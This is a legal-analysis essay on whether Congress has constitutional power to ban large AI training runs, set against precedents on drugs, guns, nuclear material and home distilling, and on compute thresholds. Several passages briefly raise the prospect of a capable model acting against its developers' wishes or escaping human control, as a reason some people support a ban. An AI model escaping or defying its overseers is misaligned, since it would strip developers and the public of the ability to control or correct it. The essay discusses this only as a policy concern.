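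That law bans producing chemical weapons, as well as developing, possessing or using them. It defines chemical weapons to include practically any toxic chemical not intended for a peaceful purpose. Read literally, it covered what Bond had done. The prosecutors had given up arguing that the Commerce Clause supported the charge, so they had to rely on the treaty.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that states normally punish local assaults and that a court should not conclude that Congress has taken over that work unless Congress has clearly said so. On the government's reading, the law would have become "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". He held that the law did not cover Bond, so he did not need to decide whether Congress could have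 punished her or whether *Holland* was right. Antonin Scalia, Thomas and Samuel Alito, the last two of whom are still on the Court, thought that the law plainly did cover her and that Congress had no power to go so far.

Roberts left the ban in place for warfare, terrorism and similar uses, so the ruling is mainly a warning about drafting. A training ban with a threshold of 10^25 operations would leave little doubt about whom Congress meant to cover, and states have no long tradition of prosecuting people for training AI models. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on systems with features that "could lead to" superintelligence is more open to a narrow reading. If prosecutors used it against a student whose small program could modify its own code, a judge might well follow *Bond* and hold that Congress meant something much larger, which would free the student but leave the ban in force for big companies.

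### Whether AI belongs in this class

Some of the people who build AI have compared it to nuclear technology. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A week earlier Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, had written that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. None of these people was proposing a US training ban, but a government lawyer defending one would certainly quote them.

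The argument for treating AI like nuclear material is that the danger begins when it is made, before any sale. Enough plutonium for a bomb is dangerous if stolen, even if its maker never meant to part with it. A very capable model might also be dangerous without being sold, since a thief could copy it or it might act against its developers' wishes. No state can protect its residents from a project in another state, so on this view the federal government should control such things for the same reason it controls the army. Campaigners often extend the comparison to AI chips, which, like nuclear material, are scarce and hard to make.

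The legal objection is that calling something a matter of national security does not give Congress any power it lacked before. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Robel* (1967) that national defence "cannot be deemed an end in itself" that justifies any law meant to promote it. The case was about individual rights, specifically a shipyard worker's right to belong to the Communist Party, but Chief Justice Earl Warren stated the point generally. The Constitution's phrase "the common Defence" appears in the clause on taxing and spending, and does not by itself let Congress ban anything. Critics can also cite *Woods*, where Douglas wrote that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress says it is using. A law can therefore be valid even if Congress named the wrong power, but by the same reasoning a finding about defence cannot validate a law that no power supports.

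The objection is correct, but the government can largely avoid it by relying on the war powers themselves. It would have to show that a training ban is a reasonable means of defending the country, and judges usually defer to Congress and the president about military threats. The government would have a fairly good case for banning the training of models that could help a hostile state design weapons or attack American computer networks, especially if foreign spies were likely to steal them.

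The national defence argument would be weaker for the danger that worries many supporters most, that a model might escape human control with no enemy involved. No court has decided whether the war powers cover a threat of that kind. A challenger would add that the 1946 Act helped the United States build an arsenal, while a complete ban on superintelligence would deny the country a technology that its rivals might develop. Supporters could answer that the United States has given up biological weapons entirely and in 1990 made it a crime for anyone to develop them, though Congress passed that law to carry out a treaty.

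## The view that making a thing is not commerce, and the home-distilling case

If the war powers did not support a training ban, the government would have to rely on the Commerce Clause, and opponents would argue that making something is not commerce. The Supreme Court mostly agreed until the late 1930s. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have called for a return to a similarly narrow reading of the clause, according to Vox's *The Supreme Court could legalize moonshine, and ruin everything else* (2026). The Court has agreed to hear a case about people who want to make spirits at home, but the case probably won't be a good chance to reopen the question, because the government is defending the law only as a way of collecting a tax.

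### Sugar, cotton and coal

The distinction between manufacture and commerce began as a way to protect a state's power to ban production. Iowa had banned making liquor for drinking, and J. S. Kidd, a distiller who sold his product outside the state, argued that only Congress could interfere with his business. In an early case on the distinction, *Kidd v. Pearson* (1888), the Supreme Court let Iowa shut him down. The justices reasoned that if manufacture counted as commerce, Congress would control farming, mining and every other kind of production, and the states would lose their power over all of it.

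Seven years later the Court used it against the federal government. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought four Philadelphia refineries, which gave it about 98 per cent of the country's sugar refining. The government sued under the new antitrust law to undo the purchases. In *United States v. E.C. Knight Co.* (1895), eight of the nine justices ruled against the government. Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote, "Commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not a part of it." He accepted that a refining monopoly might affect trade across the country but considered that effect indirect. Under his reasoning, even sugar made for sale in another state was not yet part of interstate commerce.

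In 1916 Congress tried to get round this by regulating shipment rather than employment. It forbade anyone to ship goods across state lines from a factory that had recently employed children under 14, or had made 14- and 15-year-olds work more than eight hours a day. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, sued, and in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Court struck the law down by five votes to four. It had earlier let Congress stop shipments of lottery tickets and impure food, but Justice William Day said those things were harmful in themselves. Cotton cloth is harmless whoever made it, he reasoned, so Congress was really trying to control production. Even under Day's reasoning, Congress might have been able to stop people sending a dangerous model's weights to another state, because the model itself would be harmful.

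*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a federal system for setting coal miners' hours and wages. Its defenders pointed out that a coal strike could stop trade across the country. Justice George Sutherland answered that an effect on commerce had to be direct, whatever its size. If mining one ton of coal affects commerce indirectly, he reasoned, mining millions of tons does too. This rule, the opposite of aggregation, would put a billion-dollar training run as far beyond Congress's power as a student's experiment.

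The rule lasted less than a year. In 1937 the Court upheld federal labour law as applied to a steel manufacturer, and in *United States v. Darby* (1941) it unanimously overruled *Hammer*. The Court upheld charges against Fred Darby, a Georgia lumber maker who had paid his workers less than the new federal minimum wage of 25 cents an hour. Justice Harlan Stone held that Congress may keep goods out of interstate commerce whatever its motive, and may also regulate how people make those goods, because low wages in one state drive down wages in others.

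Stone accepted that manufacture is not commerce, but he allowed Congress to regulate it because of its effect on commerce. Wickard v. Filburn extended that reasoning to goods that nobody sells. So the claim that making a thing is not commerce is still correct under the modern cases. The dispute is over whether its effects on commerce are enough to let Congress regulate it.

### Thomas's argument against the effects test

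Thomas joined the majority in *Lopez*, the school-zone case, and wrote a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He argued from the meaning of "commerce", as he later did in *Raich*, and from the rest of the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations, among the states and with Indian tribes. Manufacturing doesn't fit that wording, because Americans can trade with a foreign nation but don't assemble a car "with" one. Thomas wrote that the parts may have come from many states, but the assembly happens in a particular place. His argument fits most training runs well, because the computation happens in one building unless the developer spreads it across several.

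He also pointed to the powers the Constitution separately gives Congress over bankruptcy, counterfeiting, patents, and weights and measures, all of which substantially affect commerce. If the commerce power covered everything with such an effect, the framers would have had little reason to list these powers. Aggregation sets no limit of its own, because a judge can always define the class of activity broadly enough for its effects to be large.

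In a Supreme Court brief supporting an Ohio man who wants to distil whiskey, the Cato Institute (2026) collects historical evidence that "commerce" meant trade. The brief relies largely on Randy Barnett, the law professor who argued Angel Raich's case. By Barnett's counts, delegates used the word 34 times in James Madison's notes of the 1787 convention, and it appears 63 times in the *Federalist* essays, never clearly meaning anything broader than trade. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because Samuel Johnson's dictionary, which the brief quotes, lists "intercourse" before "exchange" in its definition of commerce, and people then used "intercourse" for dealings of many kinds. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has built a rival theory on this wider sense. It would let Congress regulate activities that cause problems across state lines, and a training ban would fit it easily.

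Even if Barnett is right about the meaning of "commerce", the government could still rely on the Necessary and Proper Clause, as Scalia did in *Raich*. Cato answers that "necessary" requires a close connection. It quotes an 1819 newspaper essay in which Chief Justice John Marshall, writing under a pseudonym, denied that he had approved means with only a "remote" or "distant" connection to Congress's aims. Cato also argues that a law is not "proper" if it takes over work that belongs to the states.

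Cato cites *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case about compulsory health insurance, in support of this. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the clause does not allow Congress to exercise a "great substantive and independent power", or to bring under its control people who would otherwise be outside it. He and four other justices nevertheless upheld the requirement to buy insurance as a tax, because people could lawfully pay the money instead of buying insurance.

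An opponent of a training ban could combine these arguments as follows. A company that trains a model on its own machines has run computations and produced a file, but it has not yet traded with anyone. If it sends the file to people in other states or sells them access, Congress may regulate or even forbid that. Until then, the training is a matter for the state where it happens, as sugar refining once was. Danger does not give Congress the power to act, since murder is dangerous too and Congress has no general power to punish it. And the power to outlaw a whole field of research is too large to be merely a means of regulating sales.

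On this view, Congress could still ban selling access to a model across state lines, which would remove most companies' main reason to pay for a large training run. But that ban would not stop a company that kept the model for its own use. It would also come too late if, as some supporters of a training ban think, the danger begins before any sale.

### What a return to the old rule would cost

The old distinction failed partly because it kept Congress from dealing with problems that states could not solve alone. No single state could break up the sugar monopoly. States that restricted child labour risked losing mills to states that did not, and after *Hammer* Congress could not help them by regulating commerce. Congress then imposed a heavy tax on the profits of factories that used child labour, but the Court struck it down in 1922. A state that banned large training runs would have a similar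 problem, because developers could move to another state and the people who had wanted the ban would face the same risk as before.

Many laws now depend on the newer cases, including, according to Vox, the federal minimum wage, the ban on child labour and the ban on whites-only lunch counters. Thomas acknowledged in *Lopez* that it might be too late to start over. In the same case, Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote that the legal system had an immense stake in keeping this part of the law stable. Cato replies that the Court has put getting the Constitution right ahead of precedent before, most recently when it overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. But a ruling that Congress cannot regulate production would unsettle far more of the economy than that decision did, and the Court has shown little sign of wanting that. In December 2025 it declined to hear the Massachusetts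 cannabis businesses' challenge to *Raich*.

The Court is more likely to make a smaller change. It could keep *Darby* and hold only that Congress may not ban people from making things that they keep for themselves and never sell. That would protect Monson's six marijuana plants and might protect a university lab that deletes its model, but it would not protect a company that trains models to sell access to them.

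### A ban on stills at home

The home-distilling case began with people who make things for themselves. Federal law taxes spirits as soon as they exist, usually at $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol), or about $2.14 on an ordinary bottle of whiskey. Because the tax depends on both volume and strength, officials need to see what comes out of a still. Distillers must register their stills, get a permit, put up a sign, give inspectors any keys they need and let them in at any hour.

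The tax code forbids distilleries in any dwelling house, in any shed or yard connected with one, on a boat, or where somebody makes beer or wine. Anyone who breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress lets people make limited amounts of beer and wine at home but has made no such exception for spirits.

Congress banned home stills to stop people evading the tax on spirits, as they had done since it was first imposed in 1791. Solicitor General D. John Sauer and colleagues (2026) recount in the government's petition to the Supreme Court that Congress first banned stills in dwelling houses in July 1866. The Treasury reported that year that people had hidden "great numbers of small stills" in city garrets and cellars. In 1867 a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of the country's spirits were escaping the tax, and in 1868 Congress passed a much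 longer law that kept the ban on home stills and extended it to more locations.

Rick Morris, whose company makes stills, founded the Hobby Distillers Association to get this ban lifted. One of its more than 1,300 members, Scott McNutt, legally makes fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house and wants to distill spirits to drink. In 2014 federal officials warned him by letter that he might be breaking the law. The association, Morris, McNutt and two other members sued in December 2023. In July 2024 a federal trial judge in Texas held that neither the taxing power nor the commerce power supported the ban. The government appealed, relying only on the taxing power.

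### Two appeals courts, eleven days apart

On April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the hobbyists in *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*. Judge Edith Jones (2026), who had criticised the machine-gun ban in 1997, wrote the opinion. She did not consider the government's Commerce Clause argument because the government had given it up.

Jones began with the power to tax, which she defined as the power to demand money. The home-distilling ban does not require anyone to pay. She called it an "anti-revenue provision" because it stops people making a product that Congress could have taxed. She relied on Roberts's point in *NFIB* that a tax leaves people the lawful choice of doing the thing and paying the tax. The hobbyists could not lawfully distil at home, no matter how much they were willing to pay.

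Jones then asked whether the ban was "necessary" for collecting the tax. Marshall's test requires a law to be "plainly adapted" to a legitimate aim, and she declined to treat this as another rational basis test. She thought the government could protect its revenue by licensing home distillers and punishing those who cheated, as it does with commercial ones. It could also tax a still according to its capacity, which Congress had considered in the 1860s. She compared the case to *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), in which the Court struck down a ban on selling a flammable mixture of lamp oils. The government had defended that ban as a way to increase sales of other oils, which it taxed.

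Finally, she held that the ban was not "proper", because it took over the states' power to regulate what people do at home. She reasoned that if Congress may forbid an activity because somebody might hide taxable income from it, it could also outlaw home businesses and remote work.

The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result on April 21. John Ream, who owns a brewery in Ohio, wanted to make whiskey at home. Judge Raymond Kethledge (2026), in *Ream v. United States Department of the Treasury*, agreed with Jones that the taxing power alone could not support the ban, because the ban does not require anyone to pay anything. But he thought the ban was a necessary and proper way of collecting the tax.

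Kethledge took the meaning of "necessary" from *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid tobacco companies to put coupons or prizes in their packets. The Court said that Congress may regulate the manufacture of a taxed product in any way that is not unreasonable. Kethledge found the reason for the distilling rule almost self-evident: a still is easier to hide in a house than in a registered distillery, and inspectors cannot easily search a house at night.

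Ream argued that the ban was costing the government money, because he would gladly pay the tax. Kethledge replied that Congress could consider everyone else who might distil at home. He said many of them would not pay, and their untaxed whiskey would replace taxed whiskey from the shops. He added that Ream had not offered to give inspectors the keys to his house or to put up a sign announcing his still.

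Kethledge considered the law "proper" because he was satisfied that Congress really had been trying to collect revenue. Ream warned that by the same logic Congress could put a small tax on bread and then ban home baking. Kethledge answered that his ruling depended on facts about alcohol, including a history of tax evasion as old as the country, and there was no such evidence about bread. The third judge, Andre Mathis, would have dismissed the case without deciding these questions, because Ream had not bought a still and the government had never threatened him.

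Kethledge is more persuasive about revenue. As the government points out in its petition, every condition on a taxed business deters some people, and a registration rule loses the tax from anyone who refuses to register. The hobbyists could comply with the ban by distilling somewhere else with a permit, though few would go to the trouble for a hobby. That option weakens the reply Jones would make, that a person can register and carry on but can't carry on under a ban.

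Kethledge's historical evidence is a little weaker than he suggested. He wrote that Congress had judged the ban necessary after a month of testimony, but that testimony came in 1867, after Congress first banned home stills. Congress did keep the ban when it rewrote the law in 1868. Jones was right that the government can now investigate evasion more easily than it could in the nineteenth century, but Ream had argued that the ban was invalid from the start, so Kethledge did not have to decide whether it had become unnecessary.

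### The question before the Supreme Court

On August 14 the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and the Court agreed on October 19. The question is whether the ban on producing spirits in particular locations, including a dwelling house or a connected shed or yard, is a "necessary and proper" way for Congress to carry out its power to tax. It does not mention the Commerce Clause. As of late November, the Supreme Court's docket, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026), listed no argument date. The hobbyists' brief is due on January 13, 2027, so the justices are unlikely to hear the case before late February.

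Ream had reached the Court first, with a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed in July. He asked the justices to overrule *Raich* or at least clarify it. He wanted them to say that the commerce power does not cover local, noncommercial conduct and that judges must seriously check how Congress uses it. Cato supported both requests in its brief and asked the Court to overrule *Raich* outright. It also warned that a decision about the tax alone might settle little, because the Sixth Circuit could still uphold the ban under the Commerce Clause.

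This was a reasonable worry in January, when the government made that argument to the Sixth Circuit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief for Defendants-Appellees* (2026). By August the government had dropped it, telling the Supreme Court in the department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that it was no longer relying on the commerce power in either case. It asked the justices to put Ream's petition aside until they had decided *McNutt*, and to leave *Raich* alone because neither appeals court had considered the question.

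Vox called the commerce power the government's strongest argument and said it was not entirely clear why the government had abandoned it. Dropping the argument makes *Raich* safer, because the court can now rule for either the hobbyists or the government without mentioning that case. A justice could still attack *Raich* in a separate opinion, as Thomas has before.

### What happened when Congress ended a tax

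Another recent case shows the risk of basing a control on a single constitutional power. The National Firearms Act of 1934 put a $200 tax on making or transferring machine guns, silencers and some short-barrelled guns, and required owners to register them. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1937 as a use of the taxing power. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to remove silencers from the Act, and a Senate committee's draft would have removed short-barrelled rifles and shotguns too. According to *Federal Judge Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and SBRs*, the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that a budget bill could cut the tax on these items but not deregulate them. The tax on them fell to zero on January 1, 2026, but owners still had to register them.

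On August 5, Judge James Wesley Hendrix, a federal trial judge in Texas, held that registration could not survive without the tax. *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis* (Halbrook, 2026) notes that machine guns are still subject to the $200 tax. But by ending the other taxes, Hendrix wrote, Congress had "eliminated the constitutional basis for the regulations," according to The Shooting Wire's *Federal Court Strikes Major Blow Against National Firearms Act in FPC-Backed Lawsuit* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had rejected a similar argument about machine guns in 1994, but in that case Congress had not set the tax at zero. The court reasoned that the government still had the power to tax machine guns even though it no longer accepted payment for new ones.

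Accounts differ on the constitutional basis of the ruling. Halbrook describes it as a decision about the taxing power, while Lucas (2026), in *‘Enjoined as Unconstitutional’*, reports that Hendrix found a violation of the Commerce Clause. If Lucas is right, the ruling threatens other controls on making things more seriously, since silencers have a national market just as marijuana does.

The ruling at first protected only the people, groups and states that had sued, as OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) explained. The government could have appealed, but President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026). In October the department announced that it would stop enforcing some of the Act's provisions, according to CBS News' *DOJ says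 it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law* (2026). A trial judge's decision binds no other court, but this one helped end enforcement of a 92-year-old registration system.

Congress could try to control AI training in the same way, by taxing each large run and requiring developers to register it. Under *NFIB*, the tax would have to leave developers a real choice to pay it and train, so it could discourage training but not ban it. A later Congress could also unintentionally undermine the registration system by cutting the tax in a budget bill. A training ban based on the Commerce Clause would not have that weakness, but it would still need a Justice Department willing to defend it. In both the distilling and the firearms cases, government lawyers dropped arguments that no higher court had rejected.

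### What the result in *McNutt* could mean for a training ban

A training ban would not be meant to collect a tax, so no likely ruling in *McNutt* would decide whether Congress could pass such a ban. The case matters because the Necessary and Proper Clause supplements all of Congress's powers, including the power over commerce, and Scalia's argument in *Raich* depended entirely on that clause.

The government wants the justices to hold that a law need only be rationally related to a legitimate aim, or at most "plainly adapted" to it. If the justices agree, defenders of a training ban could argue that Congress may forbid local, unpaid training runs because exempting them would make its rules for commercial AI hard to enforce. They would still have to show that Congress was regulating a market, and explain why a precedent about where people may make whiskey supports a ban on making something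 anywhere.

The government could also win on Kethledge's narrower reasoning, but that would help a training ban much less. Kethledge upheld the distilling ban because Congress had tried for decades to collect the tax by milder means and had failed. Congress has no comparable record of failure with AI training. A company fighting a training ban might even cite such a decision to argue that judges should expect real evidence before letting Congress forbid an activity in order to make another rule work.

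The hobbyists could win because the ban brings in no money. A ruling on that ground would hardly affect a training ban, which nobody would defend as a source of revenue. Jones noted that the commerce power gives Congress more control over people's behaviour than the taxing power does.

A broader victory for them would do more damage. The justices might adopt Jones's view that the Necessary and Proper Clause has no rational basis test, or hold that completely banning a home activity is not a "proper" way to enforce rules about a business. Either ruling would weaken the comprehensive-scheme argument, which the government would need against the university lab or the hobbyist. Neither would help a large company much, because the government could argue that training a model for sale is economic activity and rely on *Darby* and *Wickard*.

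The threat to a ban on commercial training runs would come from a case that reopened the scope of the Commerce Clause. Ream's petition could lead to one if the justices took it up after deciding *McNutt*, though the government has tried to prevent that. Even then, the limit Ream proposes would protect only local, noncommercial conduct. To put a company like OpenAI beyond Congress's reach, the Court would have to abandon *Darby* and return to something like *Carter Coal*. Cato's reading of "commerce" would lead to that result, but Ream and the hobbyists don't need it to win.

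## Is training a model like making a drug, a gun or plutonium?

The judges who upheld the older bans relied on facts about the products. Marijuana grown in a garden or a machine gun built in a home workshop could enter a national market. Plutonium was a scarce military material before anybody traded it. Some of these facts also apply to AI models, a few of them more strongly, but others don't. The table compares AI training with the three products on seven points that mattered in the cases or would probably come up in a lawsuit over a training ban.

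| | Drugs | Machine guns | Nuclear material | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate market | Illegal trade, plus legal medicines | Legal trade, closed to new guns in 1986 | None in 1946, licensed fuel trade now | Large legal trade, but none in superintelligence |
| Leakage of local output | Easy and hard to trace | Possible, one gun at a time | Mainly by theft | Very easy, since one copy can supply everyone |
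| Commodity | Yes, and interchangeable | Yes, though guns differ | Yes, at least since 1964 | Probably, though models differ |
| Stable definition | Molecule, plus a rule for close relatives | How the gun fires | Element and isotope | Operations (goes out of date) or capability (hard to know in advance) |
| Scarce physical input | Some chemicals, many with ordinary uses | No | Uranium and enrichment plants | Advanced chips, which are reusable |
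| Existing stock | Illegal without authorisation | Owners kept it | Government took it and paid | Hard to count or freeze |
| Government | Can authorise its own production | Exempt | Makes its own | Some proposals would bind it |

### A market that already exists

The government would start with a stronger Commerce Clause argument for regulating AI than it had for marijuana. Developers sell access to their models over the internet to customers in every state, usually from data centres in only a few. They rent computing from cloud companies that operate nationally and buy chips from out of state. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, an essay on a Yale law journal's blog, Frazier calls training a second leading model to suit one state's rules "a billion dollar undertaking". Spending that much on computing would be hard to describe as noneconomic, and it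 is on a far larger scale than Diane Monson growing six marijuana plants for herself or Alfonso Lopez carrying a gun into a school.

The spending is much smaller near the proposed thresholds. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, but averages about 40 per cent of that in practice, does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^25 operations therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days. If chips rent for about $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. Many universities and some rich hobbyists could afford that, and the government would want to rely on aggregation to cover them. To defend a ban on superintelligence alone, the government would have to rely on the market for the models that lead up to it.

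*Constitutional Collision* (2026), an article by the law firm MBHB, applies *Raich* to AI and makes a weaker argument. It says that using a model consumes electricity and internet bandwidth, which have interstate markets. The same is true of nearly everything people do at home. In the first *Stewart* ruling, Judge Alex Kozinski rejected a similar argument about gun parts that had crossed state lines. The government doesn't need the electricity and bandwidth argument when companies sell the models themselves.

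AI differs most clearly from the older products in its greater risk of leakage. In *Raich*, Stevens worried that high prices would tempt people who grew marijuana at home to sell it. A grower who sells a plant no longer has it, but a lab that sells or loses a copy of its weights still has the original. A thief who copied one research model could supply everyone who wanted it. The developer could also later decide to sell a model it had trained only for research, without changing it.

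Stevens's point about enforcement applies to AI training in a different form. Police could not tell Monson's marijuana from a trafficker's. Two models are easy to tell apart, but an inspector can't see from a file of weights how many operations produced it. That number depends on both the number of weights, which the file shows, and the number of training tokens, which the developer knows but the inspector may not. If Congress exempted research runs, an inspector would also have trouble telling which runs were exempt, because research and commercial runs look alike from outside the building.

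It is less certain that a model is a commodity, because it is information rather than a physical good. The best precedent for the government is *Reno v. Condon* (2000), about a law restricting states' use of drivers' personal details. States had been selling the details to marketers and others, and the Supreme Court unanimously treated this information as an article of commerce. Companies sell access to models on a much larger scale than states sold those details. Models are not interchangeable in the way marijuana is, but under Kozinski's second *Stewart* ruling they would not have to be. A company that builds its own model also has less reason to pay for someone else's, just as Filburn had less reason to buy wheat after growing his own.

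### Who says AI development is interstate

The Trump administration wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March, justifies this by calling development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Lawyers defending a training ban could cite that description.

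Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who also opposes state regulation, told a House subcommittee that because of dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons, regulating leading models falls "squarely and exclusively" to the federal government. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he wrote that the federal government should govern the "direction and pace" of AI advances. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

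People who make this argument against state laws would find it hard to deny that Congress has the power to ban training. A federal law overrides state law only if Congress had the power to pass it, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). If Congress has the power to replace California's rules for training models with lighter ones, it can also impose stricter ones. The Court has held for more than a century that the power to regulate commerce includes the power to prohibit it.

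They can still oppose a ban without contradicting themselves. They can argue that Congress has the power but would be foolish to use it. That is roughly the White House's position, since the same document opposes creating any new federal body to regulate AI. They can also argue that a ban would violate free speech, whichever government passed it.

Part of the case against state laws rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, the long-standing court doctrine that the Commerce Clause itself limits what states may do to interstate trade, even when Congress has done nothing. Frazier and Adam Thierer rely on it in an article for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. Frazier and Thierer think pork producers could adapt by raising some pigs one way for California and the rest another way, but that AI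 companies can't afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rules would change the model that everyone gets.

That is an argument against state power, but the facts behind it support federal power. If a decision about one training run changes a product used across the country, the run substantially affects interstate commerce. Someone who supports federal limits on state training rules can't consistently agree with Thomas that production isn't commerce. If the commerce power doesn't cover a training run in Texas, Congress would need another power, such as defence, to stop Texas from regulating the run.

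None of this would bind a court. The framework is advice to Congress, and a later administration could disown it. Companies that welcomed it could argue the opposite in a lawsuit, because judges usually hold a party to an earlier position only if the party won a case by taking it. The framework is still useful evidence under the rational basis test, because an administration that did not want to ban training believed more than the test requires. The same statement would count for more if Congress put it into a law limiting state regulation.

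The word "inherently" is too strong, though. Frazier and Thierer say that training relies on data centres around the country and abroad, and that the finished model is a set of files with no fixed home. But a developer can also train a large model in one building and keep the files there. The White House would let states use zoning laws to decide where AI infrastructure goes, so a state could refuse a data centre but not regulate the training inside it. That is an odd result if the whole activity is interstate by nature. The framework also leaves the use of models more to the states than their development, but MBHB says the two are hard to separate because companies use their customers' conversations to update their models.

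### A legal line that moves

The older bans are mostly clear about what they cover. A chemist can identify heroin, and a physicist can measure how much uranium-235 is in a sample. Congress defined machine guns in 1934, but people still argue about the definition. Federal officials had classed bump stocks, attachments that use a rifle's recoil to make it fire rapidly, as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that they did not meet the definition.

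A training ban based on operations would define the crime by how much computation a training run uses. A run over the limit would be illegal even if it produced a useless model, while training a dangerous model would be legal if the run stayed under the limit. Prosecutors would need computer logs, chip records or electricity bills to prove the total, and rules for adding it up. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, stops, and uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it a month later. The company has exceeded a limit of 10^25 only if the law counts the two stages together.

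The bigger problem is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Senator Hawley's bill sets its threshold at 10^26, so it would have missed most of the year's models from one of the leading developers. The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill would catch more of them, but it might not catch them all, because Kaplan also wrote that many had used "considerably less" than 10^26 (quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a 2026 LessWrong post by backslashN).

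Vladimir Nesov, who replied to that post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models did use more than 10^26. He also guessed that better training methods in 2026 had made each operation go about three times as far, so that a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would now need about 10^26. If the requirement keeps falling by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *C* operations today will slip under a threshold *T* after

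log(*C*/*T*) / log(*g*) years.

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained with 10^25, the threshold, in about 2.1 years. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, that would take about 1.3 years.

A law that counted only part of the training would do worse. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Radar Digital reported from Kaplan's figures that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

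When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June it has recommended a lower threshold, 10^25, for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He wants regulators to consider the size of the training run, what models can do and how much they speed up AI research. He was discussing regulation, and a criminal ban needs a clearer line than a reporting rule does.

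A judge would probably not strike down a ban just because Congress had picked a poor threshold, since the rational basis test allows rough lines. But an outdated threshold would weaken the government's argument that exempting in-house or research runs would undermine a comprehensive scheme. A university that had used 2 × 10^25 operations could answer that companies were legally building equally capable models with 9 × 10^24, so its own run hardly mattered. That answer wouldn't be very strong against a new law, but it would get stronger every year that Congress left the threshold unchanged.

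Congress could let an agency adjust the threshold. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the Attorney General to add new drugs to the schedules temporarily, even though each addition made new conduct a crime. Hawley's bill would delegate less power. It lets the Energy Secretary propose another definition of advanced AI by rule, but Congress would have to approve the change, according to Congress Docket. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows for new thresholds and also restricts research into more efficient training methods. Restricting research would slow the efficiency gains that erode the threshold, but it would also extend the ban from running computers to developing ideas, making it much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

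A definition based on capability would not go out of date in this way. But developers often cannot know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then they may have committed a crime. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call. The department would then be able to warn companies about some problems in advance, though it would also have to guess what a model will be able to do.

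Another approach is to classify the work itself. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which uses of computing make AI more capable, so that a law or a voluntary agreement could limit them. They accepted that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect test and preferred to restrict too much work rather than too little. That is sensible for a company's computing budget, but in a criminal trial judges resolve serious doubts about what the law covers in favour of the defendant.

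### Chips, cold medicine and uranium

Drug laws regulate ingredients, and nuclear laws regulate both uranium and the plants that enrich it. Guns are different because anyone can buy steel and machine tools. In this respect, AI resembles nuclear material more than it resembles drugs or guns. A training run of 10^25 operations would use about 3,200 of the chips described above for 90 days, and only a few companies can make advanced chips.

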